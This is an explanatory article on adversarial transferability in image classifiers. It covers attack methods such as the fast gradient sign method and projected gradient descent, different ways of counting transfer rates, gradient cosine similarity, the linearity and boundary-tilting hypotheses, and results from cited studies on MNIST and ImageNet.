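# Gradient alignment, shared adversarial subspaces and decision boundary similarity as explanations of adversarial transfer

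## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool a second model that wasn't used to make them, even one with a different architecture or different training images. An attacker can therefore train a model, craft an adversarial example on it, and use that example against a system whose internals they have never seen. Transfer is also a theoretical puzzle, since one would expect separately trained models to have different weaknesses.

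Geometric explanations of transfer treat an input as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input. A classifier divides that space into regions and assigns each one a class. An adversarial example is a point in a wrong region, a short step from a point in the right one. It transfers if the same step also leads to a wrong region for a second classifier.

### The input gradient and the attacks that use it

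A classifier f takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one of several classes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, and the numbers usually run from 0 to 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and return the most probable one. Their loss J(x, y) measures how badly they do on x when the true class is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

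Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The attacker chooses the adjustment using the input gradient, g = ∇ₓJ(x, y), the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the input's d numbers. This gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

The altered input is x′ = x + r, where r is the perturbation, and the attacker must keep the size of r within a budget ε. Most papers measure size with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight of its 255 intensity steps. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of r. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as one that still resembles a valid input to a human, and a norm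 is an easily computed proxy for that resemblance. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an l-infinity budget of 16/255 as common practice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research. Budgets in the two norms can't be compared directly, because the conversion depends on the size of the image. A perturbation that shifts every value by 16/255 has an l2 length of about 24 on a 224 by 224 colour image, but only 1.8 on a 28 by 28 grey one.

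The simplest attack takes one step. Close to x the loss behaves roughly like a linear function,

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + r · g,

which is the first-order approximation, and the attacker wants the r within the budget that makes r · g largest. Under an l2 budget the best choice lies along the gradient, r = ε g/‖g‖₂. Under an l-infinity budget each number may move by up to ε independently of the others, so each should move by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss, and the best choice is r = ε sign(g). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the second version as the fast gradient sign method, and took its success as evidence that neural networks are close to linear. With ε = 0.007, which for the network GoogLeNet corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, they changed its answer on a photograph of a panda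 to "gibbon".

The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, because the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, computing the gradient afresh at each point:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 16 intensity levels, they used 20 steps of one level each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same procedure from many random starting points within the budget and called it projected gradient descent. It is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

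These attacks are untargeted, meaning they increase the loss and accept any wrong class. A targeted attack changes the input to lower the loss for one chosen wrong class t. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a targeted version because ImageNet has many very similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

### Counting transfer

Transfer involves a source model, whose gradients the attacker uses to make an adversarial example, and a separately trained target model, on which the attacker then tries that example. Many papers call these the "surrogate" and the "victim", which avoids the suggestion that an attack on a target model must be a targeted attack.

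Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples for neural networks, and their transfer, in the same paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that would make a network mislabel an image, then tested the altered images on networks with other architectures or other training data. In one test they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two disjoint halves and trained a network on each. They altered test images until the first network misclassified all of them, which took an average l2 perturbation of about 1.7. The second network misclassified 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% when the alteration was random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the same perturbations up to a length of about 2.8, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with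 2.7% for noise of that size. Transfer rates are therefore hard to interpret without the perturbation size.

The 5.9% has another weakness. The second network already misclassified 2.1% of the test images before anyone touched them, so more than a third of its errors may have had nothing to do with the perturbations. The remedy is to discard, in advance, every image that either model gets wrong. If the target was wrong to begin with, its error on the altered image is no evidence of transfer; if the source was wrong to begin with, the attacker had nothing to break. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, write the resulting transfer rate as a conditional probability. For a source F and a target G it is

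P[ G(x′) ≠ y | F(x) = y, G(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y ].

The transfer rate is the share of altered inputs that also fool the target model, among those that fool the source model and whose originals both models classified correctly. For a targeted attack, both models must return the chosen class t, which is a much stricter requirement. An untargeted example only has to make both models misclassify the input, and they may give different wrong answers.

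The last condition, that the altered input fools the source, separates transfer from the strength of the attack. Without it, a weak attack would produce a low transfer rate even between two identical models. However, a weak attack fools the source only on the inputs nearest the source's decision boundary, and those may well be the easiest to push over the target's boundary too, so a high transfer rate based on only a few successes against the source deserves some suspicion.

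Papers differ in which inputs they count. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the most popular measure as the "fooling rate", the number of examples that fool both models divided by the number that fool the source. This matches the formula above if we first remove the inputs that either model misclassified before the attack. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) divide by all inputs that both models classified correctly, whether or not the attack worked on the source. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), who study classifiers that detect AI-manipulated faces in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, require only that the target classified the input correctly. The formula of Wang and colleagues has no such condition, although they describe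 their starting images as ones that networks classify correctly.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that both models classify 750 of 1,000 images correctly, and that the target alone is right on another 50. The attack fools the source on 600 of the 750. The target then misclassifies 240 of those 600, 30 of the other 150, 10 of the 50 that only it had classified correctly, and all 200 that it had already misclassified before the attack.

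| Way of counting | Images counted | Target errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | 600, both right before, source now fooled | 240 | 40% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | 750, both right before | 270 | 36% |
| Mamede and colleagues | 800, target right before | 280 | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues, with no prior selection of images | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |

Some images fool only the target, like the 30 in this example. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a one-step attack on the source network, ResNet-50, with an l-infinity bound of 16/255 made it misclassify 49.2% of ImageNet images and made the target, VGG-16, misclassify 54.6%. So for at least 5.4% of the images, the target was wrong and the source was right.

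Transfer may also be asymmetric, with examples crafted on one model fooling another far more often than the reverse. Mamede and colleagues therefore treat every ordered pair of models as a separate case, which gives 3,540 pairs for their 60 detectors.

### Angles in high dimensions

If two models' gradients at the same input point in similar directions, a step along one is also a step up the other's loss. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, makes "similar" precise:

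cos(gₛ, gₜ) = (gₛ · gₜ) / (‖gₛ‖₂ ‖gₜ‖₂),

where gₛ is the source's input gradient and gₜ the target's. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and the lengths of the vectors do not affect it. This is the quantity that goes by the name of gradient alignment. To first order, an l2 step of length ε along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by ε‖gₜ‖₂ times the cosine. With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker gets a tenth of the rise that the target's own gradient would have given.

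A cosine of 0.1 is large in the space of images, though it would be small in two or three dimensions. If we draw two random directions and rotate the axes so that one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero, also by symmetry, and its root mean square is 1/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which corresponds to an angle about 0.15 degrees from a right angle. Random noise is a poor attack for the same reason. To first order, a random step usually changes the loss by about 1/388 as much as a gradient step of the same length.

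The chance level depends on the size of the input. It is 0.018 for the 32 by 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, another common test set, and 0.036 for MNIST digits. A measured cosine of 0.05 would be 19 times the chance level on the large photographs but only about 1.4 times the chance level on the digits.

The 1/√d baseline may underestimate the cosine expected by chance, because it assumes that gradients are equally likely to point in any direction. If the gradients of two models both fell within the same 1,000-dimensional subspace, for example because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, random directions within that subspace would have a typical cosine of 0.03. A measured cosine of 0.03 between the models would then be 12 times the 1/√d baseline, but it would not be evidence that they agree on anything more specific than the subspace.

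### Three quantities in one sketch

Gradient alignment is one of three quantities used in geometric accounts of transfer, and all three can be shown in two dimensions. In this example, a correctly classified input is at the origin, and the source model's decision boundary is a vertical line one unit to the right. The target model's boundary crosses the horizontal axis at 1.2 units and leans 20 degrees to the left as it rises. If each model's loss rises fastest directly towards the nearest point on its own boundary, the source's gradient points due right and the target's points right and 20 degrees upwards, so the gradient alignment is cos 20°, or 0.94.

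In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) define a model's minimum distance in a given direction as the length of the shortest step that changes its answer. They define the inter-boundary distance, the gap between two models' decision boundaries in that direction, as the absolute difference between their minimum distances. If the minimum distance to the right of an input is 1 for the source model and 1.2 for the target, the inter-boundary distance is 0.2. A step of 1.1 to the right fools only the source, and a step of 1.3 fools both.

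The remaining quantity is the number of shared dimensions, meaning how many mutually perpendicular perturbations within the budget fool both models. If the budget allows steps of length 1.6, a step 45 degrees up and to the right and a perpendicular step 45 degrees down and to the right both cross the source's line. The source's adversarial subspace (the space that such perturbations span) therefore has two dimensions. The upward step also crosses the target's line, but the downward step would need a length of about 2.7 to reach it. No other perpendicular pair within the budget has both steps crossing both lines, so the models share one dimension. Two is the most they could share in this two-dimensional example, while a photograph has 150,528 dimensions.

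The three quantities do not always agree. If the target's line is vertical and three units out, the gradients align perfectly, with a cosine of 1, but the step of 1.3 no longer transfers. If the line instead crosses the horizontal axis at one unit and is tilted 60 degrees from vertical, the cosine drops to 0.5, but every step to the right that fools the source still fools the target.

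## Does near-linearity explain transfer?

When Szegedy and colleagues first reported transfer, they suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered throughout the input space. This does not explain transfer, because there is no reason why the pockets of two separately trained networks should coincide. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. They argued that networks behave almost like linear classifiers, that linear classifiers with many inputs are easy to fool, and that linear classifiers trained on the same task end up with similar weights.

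### How small changes add up

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold. If w is the vector of weights, a perturbation r changes the sum by w · r. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the maximum allowed amount ε, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, so the sum changes by ε m n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. This change grows with n, even though each input still moves by only ε.

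Suppose that every weight has size 0.01. Changing each colour value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 0.007, the amount used on the panda, shifts the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In logistic regression, a linear classifier whose total is the logarithm of the odds, that shift is enough to turn 99% confidence in one class into 99.7% confidence in the other.

For a linear model the fast gradient sign method is exact, so the argument is easy to check. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell the 3s from the 7s in MNIST, and an attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same budget produced an 89.4% error rate on a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

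### Why the same direction should fool other models

On the near-linearity account, a perturbation fools a second model if it is long enough and has a positive dot product with that model's loss gradient. Many directions have such a dot product, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions (a later section counts their dimensions). This does not explain why a perturbation made for one model should have a positive dot product with another's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that all networks trained by current methods resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Because learning algorithms generalise, that classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data.

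If near-linearity explains transfer, models fooled by the same example should also tend to give the same wrong answer. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this with adversarial examples that were made on a maxout network and that the network misclassified. It gave them to a softmax classifier, which is logistic regression extended to ten classes, and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored template. The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong answer on 54.6% of the examples, and the RBF network did so on 16.0%. Much of that difference arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Among examples that both models got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second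 shows that about 65% of the examples fooled the softmax classifier and about 30% fooled the RBF network.

The hypothesis predicts this ordering, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, unrelated models would agree 11% of the time, but they are not. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a maxout network, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5s and none were 8s. Models that tend to give the same few wrong answers will often agree even if their weights have little in common. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

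### What holds for every linear classifier

For linear models, part of the argument is a theorem. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, considered a training set S whose points xᵢ have labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and classifiers that return the sign of w · x + b. Usually many such classifiers label all of S correctly, and the max-margin classifier, or support vector machine (SVM), is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training point. Let w* be its weight vector, scaled to length 1. They proved that −yᵢ w* is an adversarial direction at every point xᵢ of S for every linear classifier that labels S correctly.

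The proof is short. By a standard result, w* is a weighted sum of training points,

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0,

in which only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, have an αᵢ above zero. Take any other classifier (w, b) that labels S correctly. Then yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) > 0 for every i, which means that yᵢ(w · xᵢ) > −yᵢ b. Substituting this into the sum gives

w · w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w · xᵢ) > −b Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

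A step of length c along −y w* lowers the classifier's score for the correct label, y(w · x + b), by c (w · w*). Because w · w* is positive, a long enough step makes the score negative and changes the classifier's answer.

The theorem does not limit the length of the step. One can show from the same sum that a step just longer than the maximum margin, which is the distance from the max-margin boundary to the nearest training point, makes any separating classifier misclassify the training point nearest its boundary. Such a step is small only if the two classes almost touch. Other points may need a much longer step. Suppose S consists of (0, 1) and (100, 1), both labelled +1, and (0, −1), labelled −1. The max-margin direction is (0, 1) and the margin is 1. The weights (1, 0.01) also separate the set, but the point (100, 1) has to move down by about 10,000 units before that classifier misclassifies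 it.

The source model's own gradient, which attackers normally use, also need not transfer. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) both separate (0, 1) from (0, −1) and both have a positive dot product with w*, yet they point 169 degrees apart. An attacker who follows the gradient of one model makes the other more confident in the right answer. Charles and colleagues proved only that a shared direction exists, and concluding that ordinary attacks find it still requires Goodfellow and colleagues' premise that training leads to similar weights.

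Charles and colleagues also covered models trained on different data. They drew two training sets of n points independently from one distribution and assumed that each classifier is right, by a score of at least 1, on all but a fraction ρ of its own set. No point is longer than R and no weight vector longer than B. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², some set S contains at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

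points from each training set, and the max-margin direction of S is adversarial for both classifiers at all of them. The reason is that each classifier generalises, so it labels most of the other's training points correctly. If S is the set of points that both get right, both separate S and the earlier theorem applies.

If each set has 60,000 points, ρ = 0.02 and BR = 10, the shared direction works on at least 49,000 points (82%) in each set. If BR is 100, the guarantee drops to about 5,400 points, so it is informative only for classifiers with fairly small weights.

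### From linear models to networks

Charles and colleagues extended the result to a restricted class of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w · x + b), and a network in their class outputs +1 if a sum of these values, with non-negative coefficients, exceeds a threshold. Such a sum is a convex function, so the region where the network outputs −1 is convex. Let v be the vector from any training point labelled −1 to any training point labelled +1. Since the +1 point lies outside the convex region, a flat surface separates it from the region, and v crosses that surface. Moving any input in the region far enough along v therefore takes it across the surface and changes the output to +1. The same v works for every network in the class that labels the training set correctly.

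It also works for linear classifiers, because the region on each side of a flat boundary is convex. The reverse fails, as a small variant of their counterexample shows. Suppose (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are labelled +1, and (0, −1) is labelled −1. The max-margin direction is straight up. The network max(0, x₁ − ½) + max(0, −x₁ − ½), which outputs +1 when the sum is positive and −1 otherwise, labels all three points correctly. But its output doesn't depend on x₂, so moving straight up from (0, −1) never changes the label from −1.

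They looked for the same asymmetry on MNIST. They trained 50 small neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images, and attacked them with 40 steps of projected gradient ascent under l-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. Examples made on SVMs fooled other SVMs, and the same held for networks. Network examples did much better than random noise against SVMs, but SVM examples did only slightly better than noise against networks.

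This last result is a problem for the linearity hypothesis. If every network resembled the linear classifier learned from the same data, that classifier's adversarial examples should fool networks, yet here they barely did. Networks must share something that linear models lack. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. It tested perturbations learned against one ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on four others with different training settings and on four vision transformers. The perturbations caused 82% to 91% as many errors on the other ResNets as on the source, and the shared vulnerability was strongest among models with the source's type of architecture. If the vulnerability came from a linear classifier common to all models, it would not be stronger within one architecture.

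### Moving towards the other class's average

Tramèr and colleagues tried a perturbation that doesn't depend on any model. Given two classes, they shifted every input in the direction from its own class's average image to the other's, as a very simple linear classifier would suggest. They tested it on the MNIST 3s and 7s with an l2 perturbation of length 4, or about 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly. Some altered images show a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily.

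| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the shift | Alignment with class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

The shift left the linear model and the fully connected network worse than chance, which is 50% with two classes. The convolutional network withstood it much better. The method also worked on DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 binary features cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

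The last column of the table relates to a theorem that Tramèr and colleagues proved. They treat each model as a feature map, which for a network means everything up to the last layer, followed by a linear classifier. The theorem has two conditions. First, the classifier's weights must point roughly along the line between the two class averages in feature space, with a cosine well above the model's error rate. Second, shifting an input towards the other class's average must, on average, move its features in the corresponding direction by at least half the distance between the class averages in feature space, plus an allowance for any sideways movement. This allowance is larger when the weights are poorly aligned. If both conditions hold, the shift fools the model with nonzero probability.

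That conclusion is weak, but its conditions are informative. All four models met the alignment condition, and Tramèr and colleagues found that linear and quadratic models that violated it were inaccurate on this task. The quadratic model's feature map also preserved the direction well enough, so all accurate linear and quadratic models for this task share these adversarial examples. The convolutional network's feature map did not, although the shift still fooled the network on 24% of inputs. Transfer here depends on whether a model's features keep the layout of the raw pixels, and the features of the convolutional network, the architecture best suited to images, kept it least.

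### Two fragile models that do not share examples

The same authors then showed that two accurate but fragile models need not share adversarial examples, using a dataset they built. They started with a linear and a quadratic model that were both over 98% accurate on the 3s and 7s. Gradient attacks with an l2 length of 4 transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. They then allowed pixels to take negative values and added an artifact to the images, in which two central pixels have opposite signs in each 3 and the same sign in each 7.

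The pattern is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which no linear classifier can detect, because neither pixel's value is informative by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product always reveals the class. After training on the new images, the linear model relied on the strokes of the digit, and ordinary gradient perturbations still fooled it. The quadratic model relied on the product, so changing the sign pattern of the two central pixels fooled it. Neither change fooled the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

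So two models can both be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples without those examples transferring between them. This does not refute Goodfellow and colleagues, whose explanation requires models to learn similar functions, but it shows that the explanation depends heavily on that requirement and that near-linearity alone does not ensure it is met. The dataset is artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves the same way.

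### Is a network linear over the length of an attack?

A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and computes an exactly linear function within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every piece along a line between two inputs. Using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the line from a test image to its fast-gradient-sign adversarial example passed through many pieces, and more than the line to a randomly perturbed image at the same distance.

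Having many pieces would not matter if the gradient were nearly the same in each, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was over 250%, and they concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. The more robust networks were therefore more linear, which is the opposite of what one would expect if excess linearity made networks vulnerable.

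Still, an attack can work without a constant gradient, as long as the loss keeps rising along the step. That depends only on the gradient's component in the step's direction, so the hundreds or thousands of other components can change completely without weakening the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted a maxout network's scores for each class as they moved a digit along the attack direction. The scores followed conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of step sizes. A network's scores can therefore be nearly linear along the attack direction even if the other components of its gradient change.

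Later work mostly uses linearity as a tool for attacks rather than as a full explanation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses a linear approximation at the starting image to choose which wrong class to target. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but that the way a network packs many features into fewer dimensions determines which directions are sensitive. This packing matters more for transfer than linearity does, because two equally linear models can be sensitive to different directions.

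### The boundary tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the first step of the argument. They agreed that the shift ε m n grows with the number of pixels, but pointed out that the classifier's weighted sum on the unperturbed image grows too, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required an l2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Fifty times more dimensions had therefore not made the classifier easier to fool.

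How much this counts against the linear account depends on how the total adds up. If every pixel contributes evidence for the right class, as with enlarged digits, the total grows in proportion to n. If the weights bear no relation to the image, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the total grows only with √n. In the cancelling case, if pixel values are about 0.5 and ε is 0.007, the perturbation's shift is about 0.4 times the total for a 28 by 28 image and 5.4 times for a large colour photograph. Networks with random, untrained weights are roughly in this situation. *Feature Averaging* (2024) cites a series of proofs that such networks are approximately linear and have abundant adversarial examples. It also proves that a class of trained networks is approximately linear and has adversarial examples as a result. High dimension can therefore cause fragility, but only if the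 evidence from the image does not grow in proportion.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. They generated images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM put nearly all its weight on the right half, so moving an image to the boundary means turning that half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. Linearity and 10,000 input dimensions were therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples depend instead on the angle at which the boundary cuts the data.

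Real images vary a great deal in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction of low variance without changing many answers, but the tilt brings the boundary close to every image. For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt by the deviation angle, which is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, its distance from each is proportional to the cosine of that angle. In one of their examples, the variance along the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting from 9 to 81 degrees then changes 0.2% of the answers and brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

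On the 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, the penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. With strong regularisation, the SVM's deviation angle was about 4 degrees, its weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, and the perturbations that fooled it were easy to see. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees and the perturbations were faint and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks on photographs. Tanay and Griffin therefore suspected that overfitting causes a non-linear form of tilting in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt.

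Tilting explains why one classifier is fragile, but it makes transfer harder to explain. If two classifiers each tilt by an angle δ in perpendicular directions, the cosine between their weight vectors is cos²δ, which is about 0.016 at 83 degrees. An input at a class average, moved along the first classifier's gradient, would then need a step about 64 times longer to cross the second boundary than to cross the first. So small perturbations can transfer between strongly tilted classifiers only if the classifiers tilt the same way, and there is no reason to expect overfitting to separate training sets to produce a shared tilt. The low-variance directions are a property of the data, however, so models could share a tilt if those directions carried some information about the class. The input gradients of different ImageNet models also have near-zero cosines, so it matters whether the little alignment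 that remains is more than chance.

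## How similar are the input gradients of independently trained models?

The cosine between two models' input gradients would be a convenient predictor of transfer, because computing it requires only one pass through each model, without running an attack. Its usefulness depends on how much a given cosine helps an attacker and on how large the cosines between independently trained models are.

### What a cosine is worth

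*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) compared a transferred attack with a direct one. To first order (see the first section), an l2 step of length ε along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by ε‖gₜ‖₂ cos(gₛ, gₜ). A step of the same length along the target's own gradient raises it by ε‖gₜ‖₂, so the ratio of the transferred increase to the direct one is cos(gₛ, gₜ).

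An l-infinity budget gives a different ratio. The attacker's step is ε sign(gₛ), and its share of the direct attack's gain is

Σ sign(gₛ,ᵢ) gₜ,ᵢ / Σ |gₜ,ᵢ|,

where i runs over the d numbers in the input. If we weight each number by the size of the target's derivative, this is the share of the weight on which the two gradients agree in sign, minus the share on which they disagree. Agreement on 51% of the weight gives 0.02. Unlike the cosine, the ratio can change when source and target swap places. Take an input of only two numbers, where one model's gradient is (1, 0.1) and the other's is (0.1, −1). Their cosine is exactly 0. A sign step computed on the first model lowers the second model's loss by 82% of the amount by which a direct attack would raise it, but a sign step computed on the second raises the first model's loss by 82% of the direct gain.

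Demontis and colleagues proposed two companions to the cosine. One is the size of the target's gradient (‖gₜ‖₂ under an l2 budget), which caps the gain of any attack, direct or transferred. The other is the variance of the source's loss at a given input when one retrains the source on fresh samples of data,

V(x, y) = E[J(x, y)²] − E[J(x, y)]²,

where E averages over training sets. If the variance is high, the peak that an attacker climbs on the source may be an accident of its training set, and the target need not have a peak in the same place. Both measures are comparable only between models that the same algorithm trained. One reason is scale: doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles the gradient of those scores without moving the decision boundary. The cosine ignores scale, but for the same reason it carries no information about how far away the target's boundary is.

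### Digits, malware and other small problems

Demontis and colleagues tested these measures on two binary classification tasks. The first was to distinguish MNIST 8s from 9s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and l2 perturbations of length up to 5. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the target on 5,900 digits and the source on 5,900 different ones. They used linear SVMs, SVMs with a non-linear kernel, logistic regression, ridge regression, networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and random forests of 30 decision trees. Each kind of model had a simpler and a more complex version. The second task was to detect malicious Android apps in DREBIN from 5,000 binary features. With an l1 budget of up to 30, the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any, since removing code might break the malware.

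For each pair of models, they averaged the cosine between the input gradients over unaltered test inputs. Where the cosine was higher, the perturbations crafted on the two models were more alike, and the error rate under a transferred attack was closer to that under a direct attack. For the digits, they compared these error rates using perturbations with an l2 norm of 1. Both associations were statistically significant in permutation tests, which reshuffle the data to see how often an equally strong association occurs by chance.

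Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but gradient alignment may not fully explain the differences in transfer. The simpler source models had better-aligned gradients and less variable losses, and their attacks transferred better on average, even when the models were trained on only a fifth of the data. The experiment does not separate the effect of alignment from that of loss variability. Three of the six kinds of model are also linear, which suits a first-order measure like the cosine, and large networks would test it harder.

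Cosine similarity is undefined for the random forests, because a forest's output is constant between its thresholds and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Digits crafted on other models still fooled the forests with small l2 perturbations. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack fooled it by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found the same advantage for simple sources on MNIST, using one-step attacks and an l-infinity budget of 40/255. Examples from a linear classifier, with no hidden layer, fooled networks of two to eight hidden layers 63% to 64% of the time. Examples from the network with eight hidden layers fooled the others only 29% to 31% of the time. By contrast, Charles and colleagues found that examples from linear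 SVMs were barely more effective than noise against networks. They used smaller training sets and 40-step attacks, so the weakness of linear sources seems to depend on the set-up.

The strongest correlation between gradient cosine similarity and transfer in this literature comes from a narrower experiment in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018). They inserted autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild their input, here to strip out perturbations) at up to three points in one small MNIST network, crafted adversarial examples with all three switched on, and tested them on the other arrangements. The Pearson correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.990 for the one-step attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and 0.997 for two multi-step attacks. But all the arrangements contain the same trained classifier,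 and they fall into two clusters. The three with an autoencoder at the input had cosines of 0.65 to 0.77, and the one-step attack fooled them on 12% to 13% of images. The three without one had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 and were fooled on 2% to 4%. Two clusters this far apart produce a correlation near 1 even if cosine and transfer are unrelated within each cluster.

### Five ImageNet networks

The cosines are far smaller for large networks that different teams trained on photographs. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) chose 100 ImageNet images that ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04. Liu and colleagues described the gradients as almost orthogonal, and took this as evidence against the idea that perturbations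 transfer because they line up with weights that all models share.

In everyday terms "orthogonal" is fair, since a cosine of 0.02 is an angle of 89 degrees. But the cosine between two random directions is typically 0.0026 in magnitude for images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the measured averages are about 4 to 15 times that. A common subspace could account for part of the difference, but the networks also tend to agree on which way to push along the shared directions. Random directions within the same 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.03 in magnitude, as the first section explained, but it is positive as often as negative. Liu and colleagues averaged the signed cosines over 100 images, so random directions would typically give an average within about 0.003 of zero. Most of the measured averages are several times larger.

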